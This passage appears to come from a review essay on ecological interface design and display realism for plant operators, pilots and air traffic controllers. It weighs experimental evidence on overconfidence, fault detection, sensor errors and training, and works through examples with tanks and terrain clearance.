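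The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that a detailed scene can lead people to rely more on automation and so miss unexpected things. It had only 16 participants, and the cue's occasional errors were a known kind of fault rather than an unanticipated event.

Hegarty reports that people have more confidence in geographical data when the display is realistic. For example, thirty people rated how credibly stereoscopic views of landscapes and buildings represented the real place. They rated photorealistic views highest, views that resembled engineering drawings lower, and sketches lowest. These ratings are closer to a measure of trust than preferences are, but they do not show that the trust was too high. A photorealistic view may well come from better data than a sketch, and people who have learned this are not naive to trust it more.

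### The feeling of understanding

Operators need to know how a system works as well as what it looks like, and here too a lifelike display can be less helpful than it seems. Hegarty describes a review by Barbara Tversky and colleagues, which found that animations showing a machine's parts in motion were no better than still pictures for teaching people how the machine works. In an animation, several parts often move at once, and the important moment passes too quickly. Letting viewers pause and rewind did not always help. In a study by Sarah Kriz and Hegarty, students who could control the animation still formed a wrong mental model of a mechanical system, one that contradicted what they had just watched.

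Research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that those students might not have noticed that their model was wrong. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they had discovered how little they could explain.

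The illusion was much weaker for facts, stories and procedures. People can judge fairly well whether they know a country's capital or can follow a recipe. If the same holds for operators, they may judge correctly that they know the checklist but still overestimate how well they understand the plant. They will need that understanding when no checklist applies.

Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was strongest for devices whose workings people can see. They suggested that people mistake what they can work out while looking at a device for knowledge they hold in memory. A mimic display, which draws a plant's pipes, pumps and valves, also makes a mechanism visible, so it could plausibly encourage the illusion. But household devices are very different from power stations, and operators have much more training on their plant than most people have on household devices.

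Visual explanations of machine-learning models have produced a similar effect. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed non-technical users how much each input had pushed a model's individual predictions up or down. They tested 40 people in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants built up a picture of the whole model from these individual cases, but as with the zip, their sense of understanding dropped when the researchers asked them to use it.

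Users in that study looked at charts of a simple model's inputs, but many people now use AI that gives fluent answers in ordinary language. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. Participants scored about three points better than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. This is direct evidence that people were overconfident while using an easy tool. It doesn't show that the ease caused the overconfidence, because the experimenters didn't compare the chatbot with a version that was harder to use.

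### When realism helps

Hegarty's first principle of display design is that no display is best for every task. Mark St. John and colleagues found that three-dimensional views were good for grasping the shape of an object or a piece of terrain but poor for judging relative positions. A pilot may be better off with the lifelike view when checking whether a valley narrows ahead, but with a map when judging the distance to a ridge. Realism can also matter in training, as when firefighters have to get used to smoke, heat and noise.

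Experts who favour plain displays can also be wrong about which display works best. Hegarty notes that statisticians disapproved of pie charts for much of the twentieth century. When researchers tested pie charts, they found them as good as divided bars for some tasks and better for others, such as comparing combinations of parts.

Smallman and St. John recognise a more serious defence of realism: users may want it as protection against designers who leave out something they need. Hegarty describes weather maps that were redesigned to help people infer wind direction, which depends on air pressure. The designers muted the temperature colours and made the pressure pattern stand out, and people did the task faster and more accurately. This worked because the designers knew the task in advance. They can't know it in an unanticipated event, when the operator could need the information they muted.

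This defence is limited in a control room, because a realistic picture shows only the outside of the equipment. A perfect picture of the pipes at Three Mile Island would not have shown the steam inside them. Designers can instead try to show the physical relations in the plant, as ecological interfaces do.

### A direct test

None of these experiments measured the belief "I can run this by intuition". Most measured preference or performance, and Yeh and Wickens measured reliance on a cue. Chong asked people how well they had done, but only on a routine task with no surprises. Many participants were students, who have less to unlearn than veteran operators and less real skill to be confident about.

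A direct test would give practising operators the same simulated plant, automation and information, but randomly assign them to different displays. One group would have a realistic display and another a plain one that takes more effort to read. A third group would need a display that is easy to read but not realistic, such as one with clear symbols, to show whether realism or ease caused any overconfidence.

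All groups would practice until they performed equally well in routine operation. The experimenters would then ask the operators to predict how the plant would respond to various actions and faults, and to say how sure they were of each prediction. Next, they would introduce a fault that no one had trained for and that changed the meaning of a familiar reading. At the first sign of trouble, each operator could act at once or first check other instruments, consult the manual or call for help. Operators who believe that intuition is enough should tend to act at once. The experimenters would also ask operators to explain their choice, since some might act quickly only because time was short.

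Average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct predictions then gives a measure of overconfidence. The invented figures below show the pattern that would suggest realistic displays make people overconfident.

| Display | Situation | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Familiar | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Plain | Unfamiliar | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Realistic | Familiar | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
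| Realistic | Unfamiliar | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

Both groups understand the unfamiliar situation equally badly, but the group with the plain display largely realises it. Moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations adds 10 points of overconfidence with the plain display and 30 with the realistic one, and the 20-point difference is the effect of interest. If confidence fell equally in both groups, the realistic display might still be worse for some tasks, but it would not have made operators think they could manage by intuition. A fault can surprise each operator only once, so the experiment would need many operators.

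## Can a graphical display support events its designers did not foresee?

Vicente and Rasmussen intended ecological interfaces to help operators with faults the designers did not foresee. The designer works out which relations hold in a plant when it runs properly, then draws them on the screen.

### How a fault breaks a constraint

A plant's measurements are related to one another because of how the plant is built and what it is for. Each relation is a constraint, and the plant is working normally when all its constraints hold. A fault changes the plant, so it breaks at least one constraint. An operator who can see the constraints may therefore notice the break, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

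Suppose that 6 litres of water a second flow into a tank through one pipe and 4 flow out through another. The tank should therefore gain 2 litres a second. The level gauge shows an increase of only 1. The amount missing each second is

6 − 4 − 1 = 1 litre

Unless one of the readings is wrong, water is leaving by a route that the display doesn't show, perhaps a crack in the tank or a drain that someone left open. Mass is still conserved, but the tank now has an opening besides the two its designers gave it.

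An ordinary alarm could easily miss this. The tank is still filling, and all three readings may be within their usual ranges even though the combination is wrong.

The operator needs all three readings to see the problem. Without the outflow reading, the operator would see 6 litres entering and 1 accumulating, and could assume the other 5 were flowing out. Because nobody knows in advance which constraint a fault will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display must show every constraint that matters to the plant's goals, and every variable in each constraint.

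A computer could do this subtraction, and control engineers had already designed automatic systems that compare a plant's readings with a model of normal behaviour. Vicente and Rasmussen chose to leave detection, diagnosis and response to the operator. Their argument doesn't require that choice, since a plant could have both an automatic check and a graphical display. The display is probably most useful after the check has raised an alarm, when the operator has to work out where the water is going.

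### Five descriptions of one plant

Designers use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at several levels, to find the constraints systematically. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, applied it to DURESS (DUal REservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant small enough for a laboratory. Two streams, each with a pump and three valves, feed two heated reservoirs. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C and supply as much water as outside users demand. The effects of each adjustment appear only after a delay, and heating an empty reservoir damages it.

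| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Water at 40°C and 20°C, in the amounts demanded |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | The mass and energy balances of each reservoir |
| Generalised function | The basic processes that produce those flows | Supplying, storing, removing and heating water |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Six valves, two pumps and two heaters |
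| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of pipes and reservoirs |

The level below shows how the plant does something, and the level above shows why. For example, a valve is open to produce a flow that maintains the mass balance, so that the reservoir can meet demand.

These links help an operator narrow down a fault by ruling out parts of the plant in turn. If the temperature of the first reservoir drifts, the operator can check whether the water or the heat is out of balance. If it is the heat, the operator can check whether too little is entering or too much is leaving, and then whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible. A conventional mimic display of DURESS shows the goals and the components but omits the two levels between them, so the operator has to work out the balances unaided.

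The hierarchy also reveals side effects. Temperature depends on both the energy in the water and the amount of water. If a reservoir holds 50 litres at 40°C and the operator adds 10 litres at 10°C, the mixture will be at

(50 × 40 + 10 × 10) / 60 = 35°C

Adding heat, by contrast, does not change the amount of water, so it makes sense to set the volume first and then the temperature. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Neville Moray and colleagues in which most people using a similar system had discovered this strategy after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to discover it sooner if the display showed the relation graphically.

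### From constraints to shapes

On the ecological interface for DURESS, a bar at the top of each reservoir shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins the ends of the two bars. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same. If the top bar is longer, the line slopes and the volume should rise. The further the line tilts from vertical, the faster the volume should change. For the leaking tank, the line would indicate a gain of 2 litres a second, but the water level would rise only half as fast.

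Vicente and Rasmussen give three design principles, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour:

- **Skill.** Operators should act directly on the display, and its parts should group together in the same way as the movements that control them. In DURESS, the operator drags a pointer along a valve's scale or clicks on a pump.
- **Rule.** Each visual cue should correspond consistently to one constraint, as the sloping line corresponds to the mass balance. An operator who follows the cue will then usually be acting on the physics too.
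- **Knowledge.** The display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason about the plant without having to hold all of it in memory.

The second principle addresses the misleading reading at Three Mile Island, where the pressuriser level indicated the total amount of water only while the loop was free of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen say the panel should have let operators see directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions.

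Perception can be quite dependable, which partly answers the concern that designing for it is reckless if operators rely too much on intuition. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people estimate size either by eye or by arithmetic. Estimates by eye were rarely exact but nearly always close. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much because some were wildly wrong.

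People also act on the surface of a display, whether or not its designers intended them to. Erik Hollnagel found that control engineers often treated a process as if its physical structure matched the picture on the screen. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people diagrams of possible faults with some categories left out. People, including technical experts, tended to overlook the missing categories. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore accept that operators will often act on what they see, and try to make the display correspond to how the plant works.

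### Experiments with DURESS

In the first test, people with and without theoretical expertise watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds at a time on a conventional or an ecological interface. In each sequence, the plant ran normally, had a fault, or showed readings that changed at random in ways that broke the laws of physics. After each sequence, participants recalled the final readings and diagnosed the plant's state. They received no training in fault diagnosis and no feedback.

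Diagnosis was better with the ecological interface, but mainly among the experts. Accurate diagnosis also correlated with accurate memory for the higher-level variables, but not significantly with memory for component settings. These results suggest that the extra levels helped people who already knew the theory. However, the participants only watched the plant and never had to control it.

In *Inducing effective operator control through ecological interface design* (1996), William Pawlak and Kim Vicente gave people much more practice. Each participant controlled DURESS daily for four weeks with one of the two interfaces, then faced unfamiliar faults. The two groups performed equally well in normal operation, but the group with the ecological interface detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

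The experiment also exposed a weakness in the design, which showed its shapes without a record of past readings. With the leaking tank, for example, an operator can see the line's slope at once but has to watch the level for some time to see how fast it is rising.

Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente extended the practice to six months. They again found no difference in the average time people took to complete normal tasks, but people with the conventional interface occasionally took nearly twice as long as usual. Comparing averages in routine work would not have shown the main benefits in either study, so a plant that chose its displays that way could easily conclude that the new display was not worth the cost.

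These comparisons do not show which part of the design helped. The ecological interface contained everything on the conventional one plus the higher-level variables, so its users had more information as well as better graphics. Showing the expected and actual rates of rise as plain numbers might have provided some of the benefit. All three experiments also took place in a laboratory, on a plant far simpler than a real one.

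### Trials with professional operators

Greg Jamieson (2007) tested the method on a petrochemical process, using professional operators and a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Lau and colleagues then ran a similar trial for nuclear power.

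The researchers recruited six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one, a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor. Each crew had one reactor operator and one turbine operator. The ecological interface covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators. The researchers compared this interface with a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels and with an improved version that kept the mimic diagrams but added some graphics and small trend plots.

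Each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in only three of them. The researchers scored each scenario in two parts, a detection phase covering the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. An expert in the process watched the operators and awarded up to three points for each desirable action on a list chosen in advance. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the workload operators reported.

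| | Disturbance covered by procedures | Disturbance not covered by procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Negligible difference | Marked advantage for the ecological interface |
| Mitigation | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |

The interaction behind this pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. The pattern fits the argument about broken constraints fairly well. Operators can see from a broken constraint that something is wrong before they can see what to do, and the ecological interface helped when they had to notice the problem.

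Vicente and Rasmussen's theory also predicted an advantage in mitigation, but none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators spend much of that phase carrying out plans, which takes less problem solving. They also note that all three displays used the traditional display's controls. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

The evidence is also thin. Each crew used each display once with each kind of scenario, so the key comparison rests on six scores per display. The expert who scored the crews could presumably see which display they were using. However, the ecological interface should have been at a disadvantage, because the operators had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, while the traditional display reproduced panels from their own plant.

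No experiment can include an event that nobody foresaw, because someone has to program it. Lau and colleagues used events that were unfamiliar to operators and that the plant's procedures did not cover, which is a reasonable substitute. But the same researchers designed and evaluated the ecological interface. The test would be stronger if outsiders chose the faults after the designers had finished.

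### A terrain display for pilots

Pilots and plant operators need to know different constraints. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that after a mechanical failure, a crew normally reconfigures the aircraft if necessary, monitors its resources and finds somewhere to land, leaving further diagnosis to mechanics. The most useful constraints for the crew are therefore the limits on where the aircraft can still go.

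Synthetic vision is a computer-drawn perspective view of the terrain ahead. It is realistic, but pilots can misjudge distances and heights on it. Aircraft usually combine it with a warning system that tells the pilot how to avoid the terrain but does not explain why. In *EID for a Terrain-Aware Synthetic Vision display*, Borst, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues (2005) at Delft University of Technology proposed showing the terrain in relation to what the aircraft can do, such as how steeply it can climb.

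Suppose a ridge 6 kilometres ahead rises 300 metres above the aircraft. The aircraft needs a climb gradient of 5% to reach the height of the top. If it can climb at 8%, it will gain 480 metres and clear the ridge by 180 metres. If ice or an engine failure cuts the gradient to 3%, it will gain only 180 metres and hit the ridge 120 metres below the top.

A pilot with the Delft display does not have to do these sums, because a line across the view shows the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain. The pilot checks whether the ridge is above or below the line. This also avoids much of the difficulty with distance, because the pilot compares two angles seen from the same point. A separate marking allows for the time it takes to pull up into the climb.

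The same comparison works whatever has weakened the climb, as long as the computer has correct data on the aircraft's current performance. A warning system that issues commands may also cope with an unusual cause, but a pilot who doubts a command cannot easily check it.

In an early simulator experiment, pilots had to find and approach a landing spot after a sudden, complete engine failure. Sjer, Borst and colleagues (2007) found in *An Ecological Approach to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* that the new display gave pilots a much better understanding of the terrain than existing avoidance systems did, especially of what the terrain meant for their goals and options.

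Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2009), in *Ecological Synthetic Vision Display to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness*, compared the terrain overlays with an interface that gave commands, the main alternative to showing the constraints. The overlays improved pilots' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what it implied, and their decisions in unanticipated events. The study did not establish whether pilots had too much confidence in the display, and being able to see a limit may also lead pilots to fly closer to it.

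Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that an advisory display for helicopters would reduce workload and improve performance in ordinary obstacle avoidance, while a constraint-based display would help pilots and aircraft handle unexpected events.

### Easy to see and easy to control

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discuss several misconceptions about ecological interfaces in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen describe one in *Designing for Situation Awareness* as the belief that such an interface is simple and quickly turns novices into experts. They reply that experts make these displays for other experts, and that a display of complex work has to be complex.

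The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed, in his law of requisite variety, that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances a system can produce. If three faults each need a different remedy and the operator has only two, at least one fault will go uncorrected, however clear the display is. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that design cannot remove this complexity, so the designer, the machine or the operator must deal with it.

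In the leaking tank, the missing litre may be easy to see, but working out the response takes some thought. The operator has to supply 4 litres a second to users and replace the 1 litre a second that is leaking, so the inflow should be 5. In normal operation, the operator holds the level steady by matching inflow to outflow, which makes the line on the display vertical. If the operator does that during the leak, the inflow will be 4 and the tank will lose a litre every second, so a tank holding 600 litres would be empty in ten minutes.

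An operator could spot the leak at a glance and still mishandle it, because raising the inflow to 5 litres a second has other effects. If the incoming water is at 10°C and the tank must stay at 40°C, the heater has to supply 25% more heat to warm 5 litres a second instead of 4. In DURESS, the extra water might also come from a stream that feeds the other reservoir, and all these adjustments take effect after a delay.

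Research on novices is also limited. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* that most evaluations have used experts or trained participants. The first DURESS experiment included novices, who gained much less than the experts. None of these studies shows whether operators who can easily see a fault also wrongly believe they can easily control it.

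### What designers still have to foresee

Designers of an ecological interface need not predict the particular fault, but they do have to choose the right variables to display. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge this with a thought experiment about tying shoelaces by remote control. The operator types commands to two robot arms and reads 15 meters that show the positions of the arms, laces and shoe in three dimensions. If a lace breaks, a tension reading would help, but the designer did not realize that tension mattered. An ecological interface could also omit a variable that matters, so its users have to trust the designer.

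Vicente and Rasmussen think the gap will usually be manageable. The hierarchy includes both the laws of physics, which hold in every state of the plant, and the means of control, which depend on what engineers built into it. This is a good reason to expect a constraint display to cover more faults than a list does, but designers still need to measure the right things. At Three Mile Island, for example, a mass balance would have needed a better measure of total water than the pressuriser level.

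Vicente and Rasmussen list further limits. Designers cannot draw a constraint they do not know, and existing sensors cannot measure every variable. Readings are also noisy, so the sums will never balance exactly. If each of the three readings for the tank could be wrong by 0.4 litres a second, they could produce an apparent gap of 1.2 litres a second without a leak. A gap of one litre a second would then be weak evidence of a leak, although a gap that persisted or grew would be stronger evidence.

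### From the laboratory to working control rooms

The evidence is strongest for systems governed by physical laws. *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential* (Bennett and Flach, 2019) found that the method had been remarkably successful in improving performance in such systems, including process control. Researchers had largely ignored work shaped mainly by people's intentions, such as searching for information, where the designer has no equivalent of the mass balance to draw. The method's success is also hard to summarise because studies apply it differently, as McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in an earlier review.

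*Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes* (Van Geel, Borst and colleagues, 2025) addresses how an aircraft's limits change during a flight. Lowering the flaps or landing gear, for example, changes how steeply the aircraft can descend without gaining speed. A display that didn't update would show a limit that no longer applied.

Some of these ideas reached industry early. Leo Beltracchi designed an overview display for nuclear plants that plots the state of the water and steam on a thermodynamic diagram, in keeping with the principles of ecological design. Vicente and Rasmussen report that one plant had installed the display and its operators liked it. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers applied ecological design in process control and power generation from the mid-1990s.

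Wider adoption has been slow. In 2008, Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method, partly because it had been tested in too few realistic trials. In 2019, Bennett and Flach judged that the method had still not realised its potential to improve safety and efficiency across different kinds of work.

The effort of designing these displays may be part of the reason. Mulder and colleagues, who have designed many of them, call the method difficult and sometimes tedious, and say that it easily fails. The designer has to analyse each kind of system in depth, and the DURESS results suggest that the benefit may not be visible in routine operation.

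In aviation, standard instruments and certified training are further obstacles. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that new displays must at first supplement the existing ones and match their format. Operators in the nuclear trial also used old and new displays together, relying on traditional ones for any part of the plant that the ecological interface did not cover. Lau and colleagues considered this mix typical of industry, but knew of no published research on how well the two kinds of display work together.

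## How can a well-designed graphical display mislead?

An operator may miss a fault even when every reading on the display is correct. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that a computer-drawn display that is ideal for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. She also warned that an operator who can absorb a display without thinking may learn little from it about the plant.

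The first concern is that designers have to decide in advance which data matter. Computers let them show only the data needed for one kind of work, such as start-up, routine running or maintenance. This removes clutter, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose an automatic controller keeps the level in a tank steady by adjusting the inflow, and the routine display shows only the level. Users draw 4 litres a second, and the pump can supply up to 8. If the tank starts to leak 1 litre a second, the controller raises the inflow to 5 and the level doesn't move. The display won't change until the leak exceeds 4 litres a second, when the pump is already at full capacity and the tank starts to drain.

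Bainbridge notes that automatic control can "camouflage" failures by counteracting their effects until they are beyond control. She recommends that the automation also monitor the plant's variables for unusual movements, and that automatic systems fail obviously.

Ecological interfaces partly meet this concern because they show the important relations in a plant together. In this example, the operator would see more water entering than leaving while the level stayed the same. Other engineers wanted displays to adapt to the operator. William Rouse suggested that a computer might identify whether an operator was relying on skill, rules or knowledge, and switch to a suitable display. Bainbridge replied that nobody knew how confusing operators would find changes they had not asked for.

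### A leak or a faulty meter?

An ecological interface needs accurate readings, and designers have long worried that operators would keep trusting the graphics when the underlying data were wrong. For example, if a tank's instruments show 6 litres a second flowing in, 4 flowing out and the volume rising by only 1, either a leak or a faulty instrument could explain the missing litre a second.

| Explanation | True inflow | True outflow | Leak | True gain |
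|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The inflow meter reads 1 too high | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The outflow meter reads 1 too low | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The level gauge understates the rise by 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If L is the leak and each e is the error in a reading, positive when the reading is too high, then

gap = L + e(inflow) − e(outflow) − e(gain)

One equation cannot determine four unknowns. The operator can see that something is wrong, but not what.

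A second balance can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a heater keeps the tank at 40°C and the incoming water is at 10°C. Ignoring heat lost through the walls, the heater needs about 750 kilowatts if the true inflow is 6 litres a second and about 630 if it is 5, whether or not the tank leaks. A heater drawing 630 kilowatts would therefore suggest that the inflow meter is wrong.

A missing instrument can be worse than a faulty one. If the plant had no inflow meter, the designers could have the computer estimate the inflow by adding the outflow to the gain. For the leaking tank, the display would then show an inflow of 4 + 1 = 5 litres a second. The display would not reveal the leak, because the three figures would always balance when the computer calculated the inflow by assuming that they did.

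*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) compared an ecological interface with a mimic display that showed the measured readings as numbers, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. The ecological interface seemed to help with diagnosis when its higher-level values came from dedicated sensors. When the computer derived those values from more distant sensors, the interface still helped people detect faults and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over diagnosis and control, neither display was better.

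Reising and Penelope Sanderson, who supervised the dissertation, also tested both displays with a full set of instruments and with the bare minimum. The ecological interface with the full set gave the best diagnosis of the four combinations. With the minimum set, performance fell more for the ecological interface than for the mimic display and ended slightly lower, although the final difference between the displays was not statistically significant. A plant that installed the new graphics but kept its old sensors might therefore gain nothing in diagnosis.

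Sensor failures did not seem to harm steady-state control with either display, and the tank suggests a possible reason. An operator who turns down the inflow until the level looks steady will stop when the inflow meter shows 5, whichever of the four explanations is true. In the first three cases the level really is steady, so the operator has controlled the tank without knowing what was wrong. In the last case the tank is still gaining a litre a second and will eventually overflow.

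In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of a later version of DURESS, the simulated plant with two reservoirs. At every level of noise, people using the ecological interface reached their targets faster than people using the other display, and overshot them less often and for less time. This is the designers' best experimental evidence against the fear that small errors in the readings would make the graphics useless. But the experiment tested how well people controlled the plant, and random noise is easier to deal with than a constant error. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts random error to a quarter, but no amount of averaging corrects a meter that always reads 1 litre too high.

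A backup meter would expose a constant error if operators consulted it, but they may not, because practice with the usual instruments can make it harder to switch to it. In a simulation, Youmans and Ohlsson found that trained people adapted less well than they could have (*Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, 2005).

How a display combines its data also matters. Catherine Burns tested displays that brought related items together to different degrees in space and time. People detected sensor faults fastest with little integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, which showed no more data than the others. A designer may have to accept slower detection to get better diagnosis.

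### A false gap in air traffic

Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied bad data in the solution space diagram, a display for air traffic controllers. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram shows the headings and speeds at which that aircraft could fly. Each nearby aircraft blocks out a triangle of headings and speeds that would bring the two aircraft within 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) of each other, so the controller looks for a combination outside the triangles.

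The positions on the controller's screen come from radar, but the triangles depend on data that the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found that radar and broadcast positions could differ by up to 7.5 nautical miles. If an aircraft's broadcast position lags behind its true one, its triangle appears in the wrong place, which can open a gap that looks safe but leads to a conflict. An attentive controller can notice the error, because a triangle should point roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, but at distances above 50 nautical miles the shift is too small to see.

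Sixteen students and staff at Delft, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated traffic with this diagram while a computer occasionally gave them advice. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice before the computer carried it out. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast its position as 7.5 nautical miles behind where it really was, and three of the four pieces of advice were wrong as a result. Half the participants could also click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

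In complex traffic, the group with these links was significantly better at working out what was wrong (p = 0.046), judging by what participants said aloud. But both groups often accepted the wrong advice. Only three people rejected all or nearly all of it, and one person in each group rejected none.

Acceptance here was a poor measure of trust. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the computer had given advice about it, so many pressed accept or reject mainly to gain control, and then did what they thought best. The accept button was also above the reject button, which may have encouraged them to press it. Some participants noticed an error but misdiagnosed it. They thought an aircraft was off to one side of its reported position, which would have made the advice inefficient but not dangerous. They accepted the advice, adjusted it and later had to make further corrections.

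The researchers argue that an ecological interface is not inherently vulnerable to bad data, and that its vulnerability depends largely on how completely it shows the links between functions and physical objects. The result for complex traffic supports them, but each group had only eight people. No group used an ordinary radar display, so the experiment cannot show whether the diagram makes bad data more or less dangerous. The participants had also been warned to expect errors and had seen two in training, so a controller with no reason to doubt the data might well do worse.

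### Learning the picture instead of the plant

Bainbridge based her second concern on memory research, which suggests that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. An operator who gets the answer at a glance may therefore remember little about why it is right. She offered this as speculation, and accepted that displays closely matched to the operator's thinking always support fast reactions.

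Designers of ecological interfaces have hoped for the opposite. Deerenberg and colleagues, for example, suggested that a novice could control a system by direct manipulation from the start and learn its underlying constraints along the way.

The six-month DURESS study provides evidence for both views. Participants practised starting up, adjusting and shutting down the simulated plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, the group with the ecological interface detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. But participants differed substantially, so the group result is weak evidence of how much any one operator would gain.

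Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998), in *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*, examined what the participants had learned by asking them to write "control recipes", or instructions for running the plant, and by having the two groups swap displays at the end. Some people with the ecological interface had organised their knowledge around the plant's functions and goals. Others had learned only the surface of the display and come to depend on it, because they had not actively thought about what it showed.

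Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, point to two weaknesses in the study. The participants had no initial training, so they had to discover for themselves how the plant worked. They also wrote their recipes afterwards, and may have described a more sensible method than the one they used.

The solution space diagram could lead to surface learning. A novice can avoid conflicts by turning the aircraft until its speed arrow leaves the triangle. This rule will often work, but it doesn't distinguish a good turn from a poor one. When two aircraft are on crossing paths, controllers usually send the slower one behind the faster one, which leaves plenty of room and needs little further monitoring. A novice who knows only the rule might send the slower aircraft in front. The diagram shows more clear space on the better side, but the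 novice has to ask why there is more space there.

Borst and colleagues tried to prevent surface learning by teaching standard solutions alongside the diagram. All 16 aerospace students learned five standard ways of resolving conflicts, and half also had the diagram during training. The study took two half-day sessions with a day between them. In the second session, everyone practised without the diagram for about an hour, then thought aloud while being tested on five short scenarios. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, which left 14 students in the analysis.

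The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised and resolved conflicts. But students who had trained with the diagram more often considered the whole traffic situation and weighed possible solutions. Their aircraft flew significantly shorter detours in four of the five scenarios. In one scenario, where a third aircraft ruled out the standard solution, three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it.

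There is encouraging but slight evidence that a graphical display can teach something that lasts at least an hour after the display is removed. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance, and no separate analyst checked how the researchers had classified the students' comments. The students who had trained with the diagram also tended to take longer to respond. Borst and colleagues think these students may have been attending to other goals, such as keeping to the planned route, but can't rule out that losing the diagram confused them.

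The study also cannot settle the disagreement with the six-month results, because it used a different task, lasted only two days, and all its participants received instruction. If the instruction caused the difference in results, an operator who receives a graphical display with no explanation could still learn little more than its shapes.

Bainbridge warned that operators highly practised with computer-generated displays could struggle if they lost those displays in an emergency. She favoured a suggestion that plants show their main readings on instruments wired directly to the sensors and use the computer for numerical detail. She called this sensible but ironic, because it relies on the older technology for the more important readings.

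### Flying close to the line

An operator who understands a display perfectly may still use it to take more risk, because a display that shows exactly what a system can do makes it easier to use all of that capability. In *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems*, Comans, Borst and colleagues (2013) acknowledge that ecological displays can lead operators towards the limits of performance. They don't accept that this makes the displays unsafe, and argue that designers have mostly shown the physical limits and left out the rules that keep people away from them.

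The Delft terrain display, with its line at the steepest climb an aircraft can sustain, is a good example. In the earlier case, a ridge 6 kilometres ahead rises 300 metres above the aircraft. A pilot who needs a gradient of 5% to reach the height of the top, and has 8% available, might choose 6% to save fuel. The aircraft would gain 360 metres and clear the ridge by 60 metres. But each percentage point of error in the gradient changes the height gained over that distance by 60 metres, so an aircraft that managed only 5% would have no clearance.

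Now suppose the rules require a clearance of 150 metres. The aircraft has to gain 450 metres, which takes a gradient of 7.5%. A display that also showed this requirement would make it clear that the 6% climb is physically possible but against the rules.

*Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems* (Comans, 2017) argues that pilots need to see both the rule and the physical limit, and be able to tell them apart. A pilot must always avoid a tall structure, but can fly over a noise-sensitive area if that makes an emergency easier to resolve. At the same ridge, if ice cut the available gradient to 7%, the aircraft would gain 420 metres and clear the top by 120 metres. That breaks the rule but is far better than hitting the ridge. If the display showed only the 7.5% line, the pilot might conclude that there was no way over.

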